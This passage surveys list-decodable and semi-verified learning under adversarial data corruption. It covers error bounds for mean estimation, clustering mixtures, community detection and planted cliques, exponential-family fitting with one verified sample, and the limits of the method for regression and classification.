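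Later work focused on speed. Chen and colleagues cite two algorithms, described in their papers' titles as running in "nearly-PCA time" (2021) and "almost-linear time" (2022). PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the directions in which data varies most. To find about 1/alpha directions, standard iterative methods take on the order of n·d/alpha operations per pass, or 10 billion in this example at alpha = 0.1. Almost-linear time usually means time proportional to the size of the data, multiplied by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of that size.

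### Buying accuracy with a longer list

All the methods so far have errors that grow as alpha shrinks, even with unlimited data. This is partly because they look for a set of points that shares about alpha²·n points with the good set. According to Chen and colleagues, such a search generally cannot distinguish the target distribution from the same distribution restricted to an event of probability alpha, such as its most extreme one per cent in some direction when alpha is 0.01. Their means can be far apart.

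Chen and colleagues asked whether a longer list could bring the error down to any chosen epsilon. For normally distributed good data with identity covariance, they proved that a list of length

exp(O(log²(1/alpha)/epsilon²))

is enough, whatever the dimension. They also proved that no method can do better, apart from the constant in the exponent. When epsilon is about √log(1/alpha), the formula gives a list polynomial in 1/alpha, which agrees with the earlier results.

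The lemma from the 2017 paper does not rule this out if the learner knows that the covariance is the identity. The lemma shows that for any error below 0.49·sigma at alpha = 0.01, the number of candidates must be exponential in the dimension. But its hidden groups are narrower than the cloud in the direction of their own mean, so each possible target has a different covariance matrix. Knowing that the covariance is the identity excludes all of these groups. A cloud with identity covariance cannot contain a shifted copy of itself, so the adversary has to add points far out in the direction of each false mean, and it has enough points for only a limited number of false means.

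The lower bound shows how few added points a false mean can require. In its construction, half of the data comes from a standard normal distribution, and the possible means lie at a distance of 2·epsilon from that distribution's mean, along different coordinate axes. A candidate can be within epsilon of only one of them. At alpha = 0.01 and epsilon = 0.5, the standard normal half supplies nearly all the points that each hidden group needs, and the missing points for each group make up about 0.7 millionths of the data. The other half of the data can therefore complete the groups for about 750,000 false means, if there are that many dimensions. With epsilon = 0.25 and enough dimensions, the number rises to about 46 quadrillion.

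For the upper bound, Chen and colleagues assign each possible mean a cell of the points closer to it than to any other. The density of the data must be at least alpha times the density of each hidden group at every point. If qᵢ is the share of the i-th group that lies in its own cell, the cells together contain at least alpha·Σqᵢ of the data, so Σqᵢ cannot exceed 1/alpha. When the means are at least 10·√log(1/alpha) apart, every qᵢ is at least 1/2, so there are at most 2/alpha possible means.

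Closer means have smaller shares in their own cells, and the proof has to show that the sum still grows with the number of means. Let pᵢ be the probability that the i-th mean has the largest inner product with a random normal vector. These probabilities add up to 1. After moving the i-th mean to the origin, its cell contains the region of vectors for which it wins, together with everything within epsilon/2 of that region. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that widening a region in this way increases its probability by a larger factor the smaller the region is. For epsilon up to 1,

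qᵢ ≥ pᵢ·exp(c·epsilon·√log(1/pᵢ))

for some constant c. If there are N means and each wins equally often, the sum of the qᵢ is at least exp(c·epsilon·√log(N)). This exceeds 1/alpha once log(N) is larger than a constant times log²(1/alpha)/epsilon², which is where the list length comes from.

The means need not win equally often, and the sum might stay small if a few of them won almost every time. Chen and colleagues rule this out with Sudakov's inequality, which implies that the largest of many well-separated projections is usually large. Applying the argument directly at scale epsilon would give a list of length exp(O(log⁴(1/alpha)/epsilon⁶)). They get the better bound by starting with a coarse list and repeatedly halving the scale. The last halving accounts for most of the list's length.

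Turning this proof into an algorithm is expensive. The algorithm starts from the coarse list of the 2022 method, then uses high-degree polynomials to find a small subspace that passes close to the true mean. It searches a fine grid in this subspace, keeping a grid point only if some weighting of the data, with total weight alpha·n, has nearly the same moments around that point as a standard normal distribution. The running time is

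d^O(log²(1/alpha)/epsilon²) + exp(exp(Õ(log²(1/alpha)/epsilon²))),

where Õ also hides logarithmic factors. For fixed alpha and epsilon, this is polynomial in the dimension, and Chen and colleagues emphasize that an error of 0.01 is then possible in polynomial time. But the polynomial is enormous. With a quarter of the data good and epsilon = 0.5, their choice of constants calls for polynomials of degree about 1,500.

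Choosing from a list takes a number of verified samples proportional to the logarithm of the list's length, which here does not depend on the dimension, so the list is more useful than its running time suggests. But the guarantee requires the learner to know the covariance exactly. If the learner knows only that the covariance is at most the identity, the 2017 lemma applies again, and the list needed for the same accuracy can grow exponentially with the dimension.

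## Mixtures and graph communities

The ellipse and clustering method uses no information about which points are good, so its guarantee applies to any set of alpha·n points with a small spectral norm bound. If a population consists of several such sets, a single run produces an accurate mean for each. The proof applies the guarantee to each set in turn, treating all the others as corruption.

### One cluster at a time

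Suppose the data comes from k distributions, each with variance at most sigma² in every direction, plus any number of arbitrary points. Let alpha be the smallest group's share of the data. The same alpha works for the larger groups because the learner can safely underestimate a group's share.

The algorithm ends with a fitted parameter for every data point and a short list of centres. Assigning each point to the centre nearest its fitted parameter divides the data into at most ⌊1/((1 − epsilon)·alpha)⌋ pieces. Corollary 2.6 of Charikar and colleagues states that, given n ≥ d/alpha points, all but a fraction epsilon of each group's points very probably land in a piece whose centre is within

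O((sigma/epsilon)·√(log(2/alpha)/alpha))

of that group's true mean. If two groups have means more than twice this distance apart, no centre can be close to both, so the groups end up in different pieces apart from a few stray points. For a fixed epsilon, the means must therefore be about sigma/√alpha apart, up to a logarithmic factor. With k equal groups, this is sigma·√k.

If alpha and epsilon are both 0.1 and the hidden constant is one, the distance is 55·sigma. For sub-Gaussian groups, √log(2/epsilon) replaces the factor 1/epsilon, and the distance falls to 9.5·sigma. If the groups are only assumed to have bounded covariance, √(log(n)/epsilon) can also replace 1/epsilon, which helps when epsilon is very small. For 100,000 points and epsilon = 0.01, this reduces the factor from 100 to 34.

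Charikar and colleagues compared this with the best efficient methods for clean or nearly clean mixtures, which they said needed a separation of about sigma·√k. But *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2021) says the older methods needed a separation of k·sigma for groups with bounded covariance. It also notes that no method can cluster such groups accurately unless their means are on the order of sigma·√k apart. Arbitrary extra points therefore increase the required separation by at most a logarithmic factor.

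### Why a true cluster may come back in pieces

Corollary 2.6 allows several pieces to share one true cluster, as long as all their centres are near its mean. Charikar and colleagues argue that this seems unavoidable, because an adversary can build a fake cluster next to a real one. The learner must then either combine the two or risk cutting a real cluster in half.

For example, suppose the data contains two tight clumps of equal size, 2·sigma apart. They could be a real cluster and a fake one, or a single real cluster, since a distribution with half its points at −sigma and half at +sigma has variance exactly sigma². The data is the same in both cases, so any rule that decides whether to combine the clumps will be wrong in one of them. Always combining nearby clumps can also merge two real clusters that are far apart, because an adversary can place a chain of fake clumps between them.

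Splitting a cluster does less damage than merging distant ones, because each piece still has a centre close to the right mean and there are few enough pieces for a person to inspect.

### Closer clusters and faster algorithms

A list-decoding method with a smaller error can distinguish clusters that are closer together. For 100 equal clusters whose eighth moments match those of a normal distribution, Raghavendra and Yau's sum-of-squares algorithm has an error of about 5.7·sigma, compared with 10·sigma for a method with error sigma/√alpha, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the algorithm's running time rises steeply with the number of clusters.

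*Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time* keeps the weaker assumption of bounded covariance and improves the speed. It finds a list of means with error O(sigma·log(1/alpha)/√alpha), then turns the list into clusters. Both steps take almost-linear time.

Like Corollary 2.6, this method uses one value of sigma for all clusters. *Clustering Mixtures of Bounded Covariance Distributions Under Optimal Separation* (2023) points out that the required separation therefore depends on the widest cluster. Suppose one of ten equal clusters has standard deviation 10 and the rest have standard deviation 1. The method then requires every pair of means to be about 32 apart, again ignoring constants. If the requirement for each pair were (sigmaᵢ + sigmaⱼ)/√alpha, two narrow clusters would need a gap of only about 6.

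### A vertex as a data point

In the planted partition model, a random graph contains hidden communities, and the task is to find them from the edges alone. Charikar and colleagues use a version with directed edges, as when one person follows another online. The graph has n vertices, and the smallest community contains a fraction alpha of them. A member of a community links to each vertex in the same community with probability a/n and to every other vertex with lower probability b/n. Some vertices may belong to no community, and an adversary chooses all their outgoing links.

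Each vertex gives one data point, a row of n zeros and ones showing which vertices it links to. The rows of a community's members come from the same distribution, whose mean is a/n in the members' coordinates and b/n elsewhere. With squared distance as the loss, finding the community reduces to estimating this mean.

Each coordinate has variance at most a/n, so sigma² = a/n. Although the data now has n dimensions and a community may supply only alpha·n rows, the barrier argument for discarding extreme samples still works. It keeps at least half of the community's rows and bounds their variance in every direction by 8·sigma²·(1 + 2/alpha), so the spectral norm bound S is of order √(a/(alpha·n)).

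Discarding rows is especially useful in sparse graphs. When the average vertex has only a few links, some vertices have many more by chance, and their long rows can dominate the largest singular value. Charikar and colleagues note that the resulting logarithmic factor makes natural spectral methods fail on sparse graphs.

Substituting S into the error bound for strongly convex losses shows that some candidate mean on the list satisfies

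‖candidate − mean‖² ≤ C·a·log(2/alpha)/(alpha²·n)

for a constant C. The learner turns each candidate into a set of vertices by keeping the coordinates that are at least (a + b)/(2n), halfway between the two true values. A vertex on the wrong side of this threshold has an error of at least (a − b)/(2n) in its coordinate, so it adds at least (a − b)²/(4n²) to the squared distance. Dividing the total by this amount gives Corollary 2.7:

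number of misplaced vertices ≤ 4C·a·log(2/alpha)·n/(alpha²·(a − b)²).

The list contains at most 4/alpha sets, and for every community at least one set satisfies this bound. A corrupted vertex can't get into a community by choosing its own links, because its coordinate in the mean depends on how often the community's members link to it.

### How many links the method needs

The bound is informative only if the number of misplaced vertices is below alpha·n, the size of the smallest community. This requires (a − b)²/a to be well above log(2/alpha)/alpha³. With k equal communities and b = a/2, a must be well above k³·log(k). The average number of links per vertex is between a/2 and a, so it must grow at the same rate.

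For graphs without corruption, the best efficient methods that Charikar and colleagues cite need a to be well above k². Ignoring constants, the two figures are about 2,300 and 100 at k = 10, and about 4.6 million and 10,000 at k = 100. The number of vertices must be at least a, because the edge probabilities can't exceed 1.

Most of this gap may come from the efficient algorithm or its analysis rather than from the adversary. *Resilience*, by Steinhardt and colleagues, studies the same kind of graph with an exponential-time search for stable sets, and measures errors by the sum of the alpha·n largest coordinates instead of Euclidean distance. It only needs (a − b)²/a to be well above log(2/alpha)/alpha². With k equal communities this is about k²·log(k), or 230 at k = 10, so most of the extra factor of k disappears.

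### Robustness and computation

Charikar and colleagues were surprised that arbitrary corruption made so little difference. To explain this, they suggested that the weakest structure any method can recover despite an adversary may also be the weakest that an efficient method can recover from purely random data.

The conjectured computational threshold for graph communities is the Kesten–Stigum threshold, where (a − b)²/a is of order 1/alpha². The result in *Resilience* matches this threshold up to a factor of log(2/alpha), and Steinhardt and colleagues conjecture that no method can do better against an adversary.

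In *Does robustness imply tractability?*, Steinhardt (2017) tested the idea on planted cliques. A clique is a set of vertices that are all connected to one another. In a purely random graph with n vertices, where each pair not both in the clique is connected with probability 1/2, a planted clique is identifiable once it has slightly more than 2·log₂(n) vertices. But known efficient algorithms need the clique to have about √n vertices, and researchers widely believe this is a computational limit. The problem is a good test because the robustness threshold could have been anywhere between these two sizes.

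In the adversarial version, the edges between the clique and the other vertices remain random, but the adversary chooses all edges among the other vertices. Steinhardt proved that no method, however slow, can then recover a clique much smaller than √n. The proof builds a graph in which every vertex belongs to many similar cliques, any two of which share at most one vertex. This graph is almost indistinguishable from one with a single planted clique and an adversary. Even knowing one member of the clique doesn't help, because that vertex belongs to many of the similar cliques.

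Exhaustive search succeeds once the clique has more than about √(n·log(n)) vertices. For an efficient method, Steinhardt could rely only on Corollary 2.7. Setting a = n, b = n/2 and alpha = s/n for a clique of s vertices gives a requirement of about n^(2/3)·log^(1/3)(n) vertices. The gap between n^(2/3) and √n therefore corresponds to the gap between k³ and k².

Later algorithms closed the gap. Buhai, Kothari and Steurer (2022), in *Algorithms approaching the threshold for semi-random planted clique*, reached clique sizes approaching √n, but the running time grows without limit as the size gets closer to √n. Guruswami and Wang (2025), in *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property*, showed that a simple 2024 algorithm by Błasiok and colleagues works in polynomial time for clique sizes down to the order of √(n·log(n)).

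That algorithm guesses three vertices of the clique. It represents each vertex by a column of +1s for edges and −1s for missing edges, and multiplies the three columns entry by entry. If all three vertices belong to the clique, the product is +1 at every clique vertex and behaves like a random sign elsewhere. Its inner product with another clique vertex's column is then about s, while with an outside vertex's column it is normally only about √n.

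The adversary can make an outside vertex look like a member, but only for a limited number of guesses. The products from different correct guesses are nearly orthogonal, so one column of n signs can have an inner product of at least s/2 with only about 4n²/s² of them. Up to n outside vertices can therefore produce at most about 4n³/s² false matches. There are about s³ correct guesses, so a typical one has about n³/s⁵ false matches, which is small compared with s once s is well above √n. Guessing one vertex instead of three would give only s correct guesses, and the same argument would require s above n^(3/4). Guruswami and Wang's sharper analysis removes most of the logarithmic factors from the 2024 result.

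The sizes below are for a graph with a million vertices, with all unknown constants set to one:

| Clique size | Vertices | What is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2·log₂(n) | 40 | Identification in a random graph, with unlimited time |
| √n | 1,000 | Efficient recovery in a random graph; no recovery much below this against an adversary |
| √(n·log(n)) | 3,700 | Efficient recovery against an adversary (Guruswami and Wang) |
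| n^(2/3)·log^(1/3)(n) | 24,000 | Efficient recovery against an adversary (Corollary 2.7) |

This strongly supports the conjecture up to logarithmic factors. An exact match is less likely, since Steinhardt believes that the true robustness threshold is √(n·log(n)). The robustness and computational thresholds are close only when the adversary can build decoys. If it can only delete edges outside the clique, recovery with unlimited time remains possible at clique sizes of order log(n), far below the computational threshold.

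### Sparse graphs with a few bad vertices

Much of the later work on sparse graphs assumes that only a small fraction of the vertices or edges is corrupted. For two equal communities, the Kesten–Stigum threshold is D·lambda² = 1, where D is the average number of neighbours and (1 + lambda)/2 is the share of edges that stay within a community. With three neighbours on average, about 79 per cent of edges must stay within a community to reach the threshold. Below it, no method can do appreciably better than guessing, even on clean data.

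A small amount of corruption does not move this threshold. *Robust recovery for stochastic block models, simplified and generalized* (2024) describes an early spectral method that tolerated only about n^c corrupted edges for a small power c. *Reaching Kesten-Stigum Threshold in the Stochastic Block Model under Node Corruptions* (Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first efficient method that beats guessing down to the threshold when an adversary rewrites every edge of a small constant fraction of vertices.

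Results on accuracy above the threshold came later. Liu and Moitra (2022), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Community Detection*, achieved nearly the best error rate possible on clean graphs, plus a term proportional to the corrupted fraction, but only well above the threshold. Hopkins, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Robust Community Detection*, come within any chosen epsilon of the best possible accuracy everywhere above the threshold, in nearly linear time. Their algorithm first estimates a rough division from walks that never immediately retrace an edge, using a semidefinite program to limit the effect of corrupted edges. It then refines each vertex's label by belief propagation, which repeatedly combines evidence from the vertex's neighbours. The fraction of corrupted edges it tolerates depends on epsilon and on the graph's parameters.

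According to *Rate-optimal community detection near the KS threshold via node-robust algorithms* (2025), Liu and Moitra's earlier guarantee for k communities requires a signal of order k^102, while the KS threshold is of order k². The 2025 paper develops robust algorithms for signals near the threshold, again assuming that only a small fraction of the nodes is corrupted.

These results fit the conjecture but are a weaker test of it than the clique problem. With two communities, no method can succeed below the computational threshold, even with unlimited time, so the robustness threshold could not have been lower. But an adversary making unlimited, seemingly helpful changes raises the two-community threshold by a constant factor, according to a 2015 result by Moitra and colleagues that Steinhardt cites. None of these algorithms covers a sparse graph in which most vertices are corrupted, where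 Corollary 2.7 still needs k³·log(k) and exhaustive search needs k²·log(k).

### What the conjecture implies for mixtures

Recovering clusters with bounded covariance requires a separation of order sigma·√k, even with clean data and unlimited computation time, and efficient robust methods succeed at nearly that separation. All the thresholds coincide, so this case can't distinguish the conjecture from its alternatives.

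A learner has more information when the clusters are normally distributed with known covariance. The best possible error for a list of means is then of order √log(1/alpha), so a learner with unlimited time can distinguish clusters about √log(k) standard deviations apart, even with an adversary. If the conjecture is right, an efficient method should cluster clean data at about the same separation. At k = 100, √log(k) is 2.1, while √k is 10.

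This looked doubtful in 2017, when Charikar and colleagues observed that any error better than 1/√alpha would improve on the best known efficient clustering methods, and took this as a possible sign of a computational barrier. Methods based on higher moments have since achieved a smaller error for normal clusters. They reduce the required separation to any fixed small power of k in polynomial time, on both clean and corrupted data. But the list-decoding algorithms that reach a separation of √log(k) take time that grows faster than any polynomial in k.

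## Fitting a distribution with one verified sample

Estimating means, learning mixtures and finding graph communities all involve minimizing squared distance, which is strongly convex. Other losses can be almost flat over large regions, and the fitted parameters of the good data points may then be too far apart to cluster. The general theorem still gives the learner a small ellipse that contains a parameter with low population loss, but the learner needs a way to find that parameter. Charikar and colleagues show that a single verified sample can be enough when fitting a probability distribution.

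### Exponential families

An exponential family is a set of distributions of the form

p_w(x) = exp(⟨w, phi(x)⟩ − A(w)),

where phi(x) is a list of d numerical features of the data point x, and A(w) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose each data point records one person's answers to d yes-or-no questions as ones and zeros, and phi(x) is x itself. The answers are then independent, and the probability of a yes to question j is 1/(1 + exp(−wⱼ)). Adding products of pairs of answers to the features lets the model represent correlations. Normal distributions also form an exponential family.

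The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood,

fᵢ(w) = −log p_w(xᵢ) = A(w) − ⟨w, phi(xᵢ)⟩.

It is convex because A is convex. The gradient of A at w is the mean of phi(x) under p_w, and the curvature of A there is the covariance of phi(x). In the survey, the curvature along coordinate j is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. This is 1/4 at wⱼ = 0 but 0.00005 at wⱼ = 10. If the radius r is in the hundreds, a single coordinate can be far larger than 10, so the curvature constant kappa is practically zero.

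Let mu be the mean of phi(x) over the target distribution. The excess loss of w is then

f-bar(w) − f-bar(w*) = ⟨w* − w, mu⟩ + A(w) − A(w*).

This equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p_w* to p_w, which is the average of log p_w*(x) − log p_w(x) when x comes from p_w*. Writing out that average gives the same expression, but with the mean of phi(x) under p_w* in place of mu. That mean equals mu because the gradient of the population loss is zero at w*, provided w* is not on the edge of the permitted set. The equality holds even if the target distribution is not in the family, in which case p_w* is the family's best approximation to it.

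The gradient of fᵢ differs from the population gradient by mu − phi(xᵢ) for every w, so the spectral norm bound S depends only on how the features vary. If their variance is at most sigma² in every direction, the barrier argument from mean estimation shows that some subset with at least half of the good points has S at most 4.9·sigma. The general theorem then gives an ellipse containing a parameter w_avg whose excess loss is of order sigma·r/√alpha.

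### Using the sample inside the ellipse

The learner takes one verified sample x and picks the parameter ŵ in the ellipse that minimizes A(w) − ⟨w, phi(x)⟩. To see how good ŵ is, compare it with w_avg:

f-bar(ŵ) − f-bar(w_avg) = ⟨w_avg − ŵ, mu − phi(x)⟩ + (loss of x at ŵ − loss of x at w_avg).

The last bracket cannot be positive because w_avg is in the ellipse and ŵ has the lowest loss there. The rest is the noise in one sample, mu − phi(x), measured along the difference between two points of the ellipse.

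That difference lies in an ellipse twice as wide, described by 4Y. The square of the inner product is therefore at most 4·(mu − phi(x))ᵀY(mu − phi(x)), and its average over x is at most 4·sigma²·tr(Y). Since tr(Y) is at most 6r²/alpha, ŵ is worse than w_avg by at most 4.9·sigma·r/√alpha on average. Adding the excess loss of w_avg, at most 18·S·r/√alpha, gives Corollary 9.4 of Charikar and colleagues:

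expected KL divergence ≤ O(sigma·r/√alpha).

The printed proof compares ŵ with w* and assumes that w* lies in the ellipse, which the general theorem does not guarantee. Comparing ŵ with w_avg instead avoids the problem and changes only the constant.

The argument keeps Y fixed while x varies, so the adversary must choose its data without seeing the verified sample. The crowdsourcing method similarly required the manager to rate items only after the workers had finished.

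More verified samples do little to improve this guarantee. Minimizing the average loss over v verified samples divides the 4.9 by √v but leaves the 18 unchanged. When S equals sigma, even unlimited samples would lower the total only from about 23 to 18, as long as the learner stays inside the ellipse.

### Why the same sample fails over the whole ball

A learner with no untrusted data would have to minimize the sample's loss over the whole ball of radius r. The ball is also an ellipse, with Y equal to r² times the identity matrix, so the trace of Y is d·r². The same calculation gives 2·sigma·r·√d, with √d in place of 1/√alpha. With a million features and alpha = 0.1, √d is 1,000 and 1/√alpha is about 3.2.

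The survey shows that the difference is real. Suppose it has a million questions, and 73 per cent of the target population gives the more common answer to each. Then every wⱼ is 1 or −1, and r is 1,000. Suppose also that alpha is 0.1 and there is enough untrusted data to make S about equal to sigma, which is 0.44.

| Method | Excess loss |
|---|---|
| Treat every answer as a fair coin toss (w = 0) | 111,000 |
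| Fit one verified sample over the whole ball | 124,000 |
| Fit one verified sample over the ellipse | at most 32,000 on average |

The verified person gives the less common answer to about 27 per cent of the questions. A fit over the whole ball predicts that each of this person's answers is the common one, and the result is worse than using no data. The ellipse excludes most parameters that make this prediction because it can be wide in only a few directions.

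The guarantee is useful only in high dimensions. In this example r is √d, so the first two rows of the table grow in proportion to d, and the third grows like √d. With 10,000 questions, the fair-coin answer has an excess loss of about 1,100, which is below the guarantee of 3,200.

Charikar and colleagues note that a learner could instead estimate the mean of the features and work out the distribution from that. This works better for some families. Squared distance is strongly convex, so the clustering method applies and its error does not depend on r. If the learner knows that every probability in the survey lies between 27 and 73 per cent, this approach gives an excess loss of about 30 for the best candidate on the list, compared with 1,400 for the ellipse, with all constants set to one. Without such limits it is risky, because a good estimate of the mean can still put the probability of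 a rare answer at zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The direct method penalizes such parameters through the likelihood.

### Losses that depend on one projection

The same idea works for losses of the form f(w) = g(⟨w, x⟩), where g is convex and never changes faster than its argument. The logistic loss has this form once the label is multiplied into x. Lemma 2.4 of Charikar and colleagues covers this case. Its proof bounds the largest gap between the sample loss and the population loss over the ellipse. If that gap is small, the parameter that minimizes the sample loss over the ellipse also nearly minimizes the population loss there.

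The gap at w is at most the average of |⟨w, x − x′⟩| over a second, independent sample x′, and the trace of Y again limits how large this can be. Suppose that for some q ≥ 2 the average of |⟨x − E[x], u⟩|^q is at most sigma_q^q for every unit vector u. The q-th moment of the largest gap is then at most (2·tr(Y))^(q/2)·sigma_q^q. By Markov's inequality, one verified sample gives

f-bar(ŵ) − f-bar(w*) ≤ C·(S + t·sigma_q)·r/√alpha

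for a fixed constant C, except with probability at most t^(−q).

At t = 3, the bound fails for at most one verified sample in 9 if q is 2, one in 81 if q is 4, and one in 6,561 if q is 8. These figures overstate the benefit of higher moments, because sigma_q grows with q. The next table fixes the failure probability instead and shows t·sigma_q when x is normally distributed with standard deviation sigma.

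| Moment q | 1% failure | 0.01% failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10·sigma | 100·sigma |
| 4 | 4.2·sigma | 13·sigma |
| 8 | 3.2·sigma | 5.7·sigma |

A learner with only a variance bound can't easily protect against a very unlucky sample. It would do better to verify a few more samples and minimize the average loss on them.

### From one sample to a list

A learner with no verified samples can pick untrusted points at random and treat each as if it were verified. Minimizing the loss of point i over the ellipse gives ŵᵢ, the parameter that the algorithm has usually already computed for that point. The resulting list is therefore a random selection of the fitted parameters.

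Unlike a verified sample, these points are not independent of the ellipse, since the adversary saw the good ones before choosing its own. For exponential families, the spectral norm bound makes independence unnecessary. The inequality from the general proof bounds the average of ⟨w_avg − ŵᵢ, mu − phi(xᵢ)⟩ over the good points by S·(√tr(Y) + r), whatever the adversary does. The average good point therefore does about as well as a verified sample.

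At least half of the good points have an excess loss no more than twice their average. A random untrusted point is one of these with probability at least alpha/2, so the probability that (2/alpha)·log(1/delta) draws include none of them is at most delta. With alpha = 0.1 and delta = 0.01, the list has 92 candidates. Charikar and colleagues give the length as O(log(2/delta)/alpha).

### What a few samples cannot achieve

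The success with one sample seems to conflict with another result in the same paper. Corollary 7.2 concerns estimating the mean of a normal distribution whose covariance the learner knows only up to an upper limit. Let sigma_k be the largest standard deviation that this limit allows in its k-th widest direction. Any method that gets within

(sigma_k/4)·log(1/alpha)/√(1 + log(1/alpha))

of the mean at least half the time needs at least (k − 2)/log₂(1/alpha) verified samples. For k = 1,000 and alpha = 0.1, that is about 300 samples for an error below 0.32·sigma_k.

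The proof uses the conversion from verified samples to a list. If v verified samples were enough, a list of 2/alpha^v candidates would contain an accurate one more than half the time. The lower bound for mean estimation rules this out for lists of up to 2^(k−1) candidates, so 2/alpha^v must be at least 2^(k−1), and solving for v gives the result.

The figure of 300 is probably far too low. In the construction behind the lower bound, the untrusted data looks the same wherever the true mean lies, so only the verified samples can locate it. Simply averaging them would take about 10,000 verified samples to reach an error of 0.32·sigma_k in 1,000 equally wide directions. The formula's result also falls to 150 at alpha = 0.01, even though the problem is harder there, because the conversion to a list is more wasteful when good points are rare.

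The two results are compatible because they concern very different levels of accuracy. The lower bound also holds, up to constants in the number of samples, for the linear loss −⟨w, x⟩, where the threshold at alpha = 0.1 is an excess loss of 0.32·sigma·r. The guarantee for one verified sample is about 72·sigma·r. In the hard construction the mean is at most 1.27·sigma from the centre, so answering w = 0 has excess loss at most 1.27·sigma·r and easily meets the guarantee without any data. One verified sample is enough to rule out large errors, but finding the mean within that small ball takes a number of samples that grows with k. Neither result determines how many samples are needed for accuracy between these two levels.

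### Data with different corruption rates

Real data sets often come from several sources of different quality. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) models this by giving each sample its own known probability of being corrupt. Semi-verified learning is the special case where this probability is zero for a few samples and close to one for the rest.

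For distributions inside a ball of radius r, they find the best possible mean squared error, up to a constant factor:

r² · min over t of (1/N(t) + t²),

where N(t) is the number of samples with a corruption rate of at most t. The learner can achieve this by choosing the best t, averaging the samples up to that rate and discarding the others. Suppose it has 100 verified samples, 10,000 samples with a 5 per cent corruption rate and a million with a 90 per cent rate. The verified samples alone give 0.01·r². Adding the second group gives 0.0026·r², and adding the third raises the figure to 0.81·r². With only the first and third groups, the best choice is to ignore the million untrusted samples.

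This is less discouraging for semi-verified learning than it looks, because the worst case for bounded distributions has all its variation along a single line. Suppose a coin comes up heads either 45 or 55 per cent of the time. An adversary who can replace more than 9.1 per cent of the tosses can make the coin look fair in both cases, so the tosses don't help to tell the two apart. The ellipse is useful when the noise is spread over many directions, and here there is only one.

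For normal distributions with identity covariance in d dimensions, Chaudhuri and colleagues replace 1/N(t) with d/N(t). They prove that the resulting bound is within a factor of √d of the best possible squared error, but only when the bound is below a fixed constant. A learner with 20 verified samples in 10,000 dimensions, whose other samples are mostly corrupt, is outside that range. Using only the verified samples would give a squared error of 500. This error grows with the dimension, whereas the error in the 2017 results does not. Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that their upper bound is not tight in this case and suggest that a full answer will need new measures of robustness.

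Chen and colleagues call the optimal rates for semi-verified learning an open question. Their high-accuracy lists give a partial answer for normal data with identity covariance. Choosing an estimate within epsilon of the mean from such a list requires log²(1/alpha)/epsilon⁴ verified samples, up to a constant, regardless of dimension.

### When the untrusted data helps

Averaging v verified samples estimates a mean with an error of about sigma·√(d/v), which shrinks as v grows. The clustering method's error is about sigma·√(log(2/alpha)/alpha) and stops improving once the learner has enough verified samples to choose from the list. The untrusted data therefore helps only while v is below roughly alpha·d/log(2/alpha). In 10,000 dimensions with alpha = 0.1, this is about 330 samples if the constant factors are one.

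For exponential families, the same comparison between the ball and the ellipse puts the limit at about alpha·d, or 1,000 samples. With the proved constants and S equal to sigma, however, the guarantee for the ellipse is better than the one for the ball only up to about ten verified samples. The true limit may be higher, since both guarantees are upper bounds on the error.

With normal data of known covariance, the untrusted data can remain useful at smaller errors. For an error epsilon of 0.5 in 10,000 dimensions, a plain average needs 40,000 verified samples, while the method of Chen and colleagues needs about 85 at alpha = 0.1, again with constants of one. The advantage disappears when epsilon falls below log(1/alpha)/√d, which is 0.023 here. But their efficient algorithm also needs more than exp(L) untrusted points, where L is the length of the list. In this example L is about 1.6 billion,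 so that number has about 700 million digits. So far, the saving in verified samples is possible only in principle, except when low accuracy is enough.

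## Linear regression and linear classification

The general theorem applies to linear regression and linear classification, but for both its guarantee is no better than what a learner gets by always outputting w = 0. In regression this is a weakness of the method, because other algorithms find a short list containing an accurate parameter. In classification with one label per input, the untrusted data may contain no information about the right answer, so no algorithm could do better.

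### Why the regression bound is empty

Suppose the good inputs x follow the standard normal distribution in d dimensions, and y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + z, where z is independent noise with variance sigma². The population loss is ‖w − w*‖² + sigma², so the excess loss of w is its squared distance from w*. The answer w = 0 has an excess loss of ‖w*‖², which is at most r².

Let u = w − w*. The gradient of a single good loss at w is 2(⟨u, x⟩ − z)x. Its mean is 2u and its covariance matrix is

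4·((‖u‖² + sigma²)·I + uuᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix. The largest variance is therefore 4·(2‖u‖² + sigma²), in the direction of u. In mean estimation the gradients have the same spread at every parameter, but here the spread grows with the distance from w*. A worse parameter leaves larger prediction errors, and the gradient multiplies each error by a random x.

The spectral norm bound S must hold for every parameter in the ball, including one at least r away from w*. With plenty of data, S is therefore at least 2.8·r, even without noise. The general bound of 18·S·r/√alpha is then at least 51·r²/√alpha, compared with r² for answering zero. A sharper proof would not help much, because even with a constant of 1 instead of 18, the bound at alpha = 1/2 would be at least 4r², and no parameter in the ball has an excess loss above 4r².

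Running the algorithm repeatedly in smaller balls, which helped in mean estimation, doesn't help either. Without noise, S shrinks in proportion to the ball, so the bound is equally useless at every scale.

The clustering method requires strongly convex losses, but the regression loss for a single example curves only in the direction of that example's x. It is flat in the other d − 1 directions because one example gives one equation in d unknowns. The parameters fitted to two good examples can therefore be far apart, even when each fits its own example perfectly.

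A learner could make each loss strongly convex by adding the penalty (kappa/2)·‖w‖². This leaves S unchanged because it adds the same gradient to every loss. But at alpha = 0.1, with the hidden constant set to one, kappa must exceed 15 for the clustering bound to fall below r, and a penalty that strong shrinks the minimizer to about 11 per cent of w*.

### Why the logistic bound is empty

Charikar and colleagues illustrate the problem with classification using standard normal inputs and labels y = sign(⟨v, x⟩) for an unknown unit vector v. For this data, S is of constant order, and r probably is too, so the bound is of order 1/√alpha. Setting w = 0 already gives a logistic loss of log(2), about 0.69, and they call their own bound "essentially vacuous".

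Changing the radius doesn't help. At w = 0 the gradient of each loss is −yx/2, which has standard deviation 1/2 in every direction orthogonal to v, so S is at least 1/2. The average gradient at w = 0 has length 0.4 and the population loss is convex, so no parameter of length r can improve on zero by more than 0.4·r. Even if its constant were 1 instead of 18, the general bound would be at least 0.5·r/√alpha, which exceeds the excess loss of answering w = 0 for every alpha and every r.

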